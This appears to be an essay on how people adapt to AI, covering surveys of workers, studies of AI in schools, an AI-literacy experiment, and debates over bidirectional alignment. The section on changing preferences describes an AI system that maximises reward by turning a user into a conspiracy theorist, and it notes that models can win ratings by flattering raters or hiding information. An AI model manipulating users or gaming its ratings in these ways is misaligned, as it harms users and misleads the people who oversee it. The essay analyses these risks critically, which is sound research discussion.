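People are already adapting to AI, mostly without help from courses or tools like InkSync. Surveys of office workers and experiments with students suggest that people often adapt in ways that save effort now but leave errors or gaps in learning to deal with later.

### When workers stop checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants, recruited through an online platform, described 936 real tasks and said whether they had thought critically while doing each one, for instance by checking a claim against another source. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own ability to do it without AI.

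The workers reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that they would think critically. A worker with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 43% chance if she were one point more confident in the AI. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30%. People who felt able to evaluate the AI's output were also more likely to think critically about it.

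People's beliefs about the AI on the task at hand mattered more than their general trust in AI. General trust made no measurable difference, perhaps because the ratings for each task already captured it.

Most participants said that AI reduced the mental effort of their work, though less so for evaluating results than for understanding information. They also shifted their effort from finding information to checking it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. Some had no time to check. A sales representative with a daily quota told the researchers, "I use AI to save time", and 43 others mentioned a lack of time. Another 58 said they had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

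The survey can't show that AI makes people think less, and Lee and colleagues say they did not establish causation. Confidence might make people check less, or people who rarely check might stay confident because they never see the errors. Participants also sometimes confused spending less effort on a task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. About 72% of participants were under 35, and all were fluent in English.

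More fundamentally, less checking can be a good sign. A worker who trusts an AI on a task it does reliably, and saves her attention for the rest, has calibrated her trust well. The researchers didn't grade the work, so they can't distinguish her from someone who is accepting mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also worry about lost skills, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation takes away people's routine practice but leaves them to handle the hard exceptions. The worry is plausible, but a one-time survey can't show anyone's skills declining.

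### What students learn with AI

Research in schools offers better evidence about cause, but there is little of it. Stanford's AI Hub for Education keeps a collection of research relevant to schools, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published by the hub, reports that only 52 of these papers, about 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition.

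According to Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), some of the ways students used AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), reports that students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but that results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. A student can therefore adapt well to AI, in that they get good work out of it, yet learn little of the subject. Tutoring chatbots that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers looked more promising than general-purpose tools, which suggests that some of what looks like a student's bad habit comes from the tool's design.

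The evidence has become somewhat more encouraging during 2026. The economist David Deming found few good studies in January, and those showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and found "some cause for optimism" (Deming 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*).

Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of studies that pool earlier results on AI in education. All 39 reported positive effects, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Because the careful trials in this field disagree, these uniformly positive pooled estimates probably deserve less weight.

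### Whether a lesson helps

Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) is closer to the human side of alignment than most of those experiments, which tested whether students learned a school subject. Puppart and Aru randomly chose some high school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

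Students followed the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. This is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that one should have checked or rejected. The text did not significantly reduce overreliance, and it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

The lesson made students warier without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they missed out on good advice. One short text is a weak test of AI literacy teaching, and a course with repeated practice and feedback might do better. But a busy school or employer would probably give this kind of lesson, and the result is a reason to doubt that a warning and a short explanation are enough.

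Changing the tool may work better. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to wait before seeing it than when it came with simple explanations. The wait didn't require them to remember a lesson.

### Who pays for the errors

Even if training worked, one could object to asking people to adapt. Most of the relevant critics were not writing about bidirectional alignment. Donald Norman made the design argument decades before anyone proposed the idea, and Micah Carroll's paper on changing preferences came out a month before the first version of the literature review behind the proposals. Of the critics discussed below, only Anne Arzberger and colleagues challenge the two-way view directly, and they criticise the review without citing the CHI proposal that Hearst signed.

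The motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair was "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". In *Things That Make Us Smart* (1993), Norman, a cognitive scientist and influential design writer, reversed it as "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms". Many HCI researchers would accept some version of this principle. If people struggle with a machine, the designer should fix the machine before blaming the people. When HCI researchers propose that people should adapt to AI, they seem to be returning to the older motto.

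The practical worry is that developers will leave defects in place because users do the extra work of dealing with them. Suppose a chatbot adds false claims to drafts often enough that each of its million users has to run one extra check a week. A check in the InkSync study took 44 seconds on average, so together the users would spend about 12,200 hours a week. Six engineers working full-time on a fix for a year would spend roughly that many hours, and the fix could save users as much time within a week of its release. But the developer has to pay the engineers, and it loses no money from the users' extra work unless they leave.

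Supporters of the two-way view can reply that they also want AI to adapt to people, and at least one has argued for this in print. Diyi Yang, who signed the CHI proposal with Hearst, is the last author of a survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. It calls on developers to address people's needs and values at every stage, from collecting data to releasing the model, and not just in a "cursory post-training stage". The survey also acknowledges that most users have little influence over how these systems are designed.

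A better reply is that developers can't fix every error, because some depend on facts that only the user has. For example, a model can't learn from its training that a patient stopped taking one of her drugs last week. Norman's principle also allows for people having to learn some things. Drivers take lessons, but carmakers still have to put the brake within reach. Designers can also share the work, as InkSync's did.

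Legal scholars have a rule that places such burdens on whoever can most easily avoid the harm. By that rule, the developer should fix the false claims in the example, and the patient should mention the drug. The rule supports some human adaptation, but much less than a developer might want.

Training users to adapt to AI could become an excuse for vendors when their systems fail. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025), written without Hearst, Hua Shen calls for rules that establish whether "vendors, schools, or both" are responsible when an AI system errs, and for a way for people to seek redress. She also suggests that schools require outside audits before they adopt a product. These protections are sensible, but they don't settle whether training users reduces a vendor's responsibility. If a school has taught its pupils to check an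 AI tutor and the tutor still misleads them, the vendor can point to the lessons, and a rule that allowed this would let vendors use AI literacy to shift the blame.

### When the AI changes the person

Another risk of human adaptation is that people may come to approve of behaviour they would once have rejected. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually train an AI against a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores the AI's actions according to what a person wants. In the paper's model, that rule changes with the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can cause the change.

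In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each one after that at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the totals are as follows.

| Conspiracy theories shown | Bob's score at the time | Total, as Bob scores each one at the time | Total by Bob's original preferences |
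|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +100 | +800 | −1,000 |

A system that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will get the highest total by converting him, even without any intent to deceive him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective, since a click records what someone wants at that moment. Bob ends up satisfied, so anyone who measured alignment by asking him would conclude that the system served him well.

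This is awkward for the two-way view because its supporters expect people and AI to keep changing each other. In 2026, Shen and colleagues still listed how to measure bidirectional alignment as an open question. If researchers measured this alignment by how well a person and an AI get along after a year together, Bob's system would score highly.

Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and steer him back to those beliefs if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those early preferences might encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them.

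They compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find flaws in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the AI may hardly act. The most cautious would allow an action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, liked it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, no action passes that test, so the AI would have to do nothing.

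A good first answer from supporters of human adaptation is that they want people to understand and question AI, not to take on its values. Carroll and colleagues also accept that people sometimes want an AI to change them, and that this may be the whole point of a tutor or therapy chatbot. Their argument counts against model-centred alignment too. They compare the usual training on human ratings to judging an AI by the preferences people end up with, because raters score an answer after reading it. A model can earn a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

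But teaching people skills is hard to distinguish from changing what they want. Suppose Bob hates his first statistics lesson, which he scores at −100, then comes to love the subject and scores every later lesson at +100. The totals are the same as before, yet most people would be glad that someone pushed him through the first lesson. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. So we can't tell education from manipulation from the scores alone. We have to ask whether Bob chose the lessons, whether he could see what they were doing to him, and whether someone other than the AI could check what he learned.

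Some kinds of human adaptation do better on those questions than others. A pupil whose teacher shows her how to check AI answers against independent sources has protection that Bob lacked. A worker who gradually stops checking because the AI is pleasant and usually right has much less protection, and perhaps nobody will notice the change, including her. The workers in the survey were mostly learning in something like this second way.

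### Whether users have a say

The remaining objection concerns who decides what users should do. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) mainly criticise model-centred alignment, which they say treats users as passive recipients of values that others have chosen. They cite Shen's literature review to support their view that alignment should continue while people use a system. But they call the review "top-down and conceptual" and criticise research that prescribes users' roles in alignment. They mention InkSync only as an example of a tool that helps users check facts.

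In one study, 12 researchers were asked to keep a diary of times when a language model's answer didn't fit the situation, and then to attend a three-hour workshop. One participant asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for help planning research on mental health, and the AI suggested that the research would fall short unless it included people in the middle of a crisis.

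The participants then imagined how they would like to handle such problems. Many wanted to adjust the model or understand its slant, for instance with a world map showing where an answer's material came from. Some preferred to put the AI aside when it conflicted with their values, which the researchers count as itself a form of alignment. One group wanted to deal with AI collectively by sharing prompts and making its environmental impact visible.

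The choice not to use AI is the most valuable addition here. The review asks people to consider the ethics of using AI at all, but someone whose employer requires it has no choice, whatever they conclude. People who never use the system may have even less say, and they still have to adjust to somebody else's decision. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to take notes. Students can also lose motivation when they learn that their teachers used AI, according to Meltzer (2026) in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*.

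It is slightly unfair to call a literature review "top-down", since its job was to organise published research. Supporters of the two-way view have also called for participation. In the education chapter, Shen recommends involving teachers, students and parents early and throughout the design of a system, and giving them ways to report problems that feed into updates. This answers the objection in principle, but consultation doesn't necessarily give people power, and the chapter doesn't cover what happens when parents object and the school wants to go ahead.

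The workshops have the same problem on a smaller scale. Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks, and seven of the 12 participants worked in AI or HCI, so they can hardly represent the patients and office workers whom others have left out. The researchers also admit that new controls would risk being "performative" unless developers connected them to something that changes the model.

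The researchers also acknowledge that asking users to take part could shift the work of alignment onto people who lack the time or the wish to do it. They want participation to be optional and developers to stay responsible for the harm their systems cause. One participant said she "wasn't really interested to learn" prompting techniques. When the researchers asked the group how users might contribute to alignment, many answers were about what the AI should do differently.
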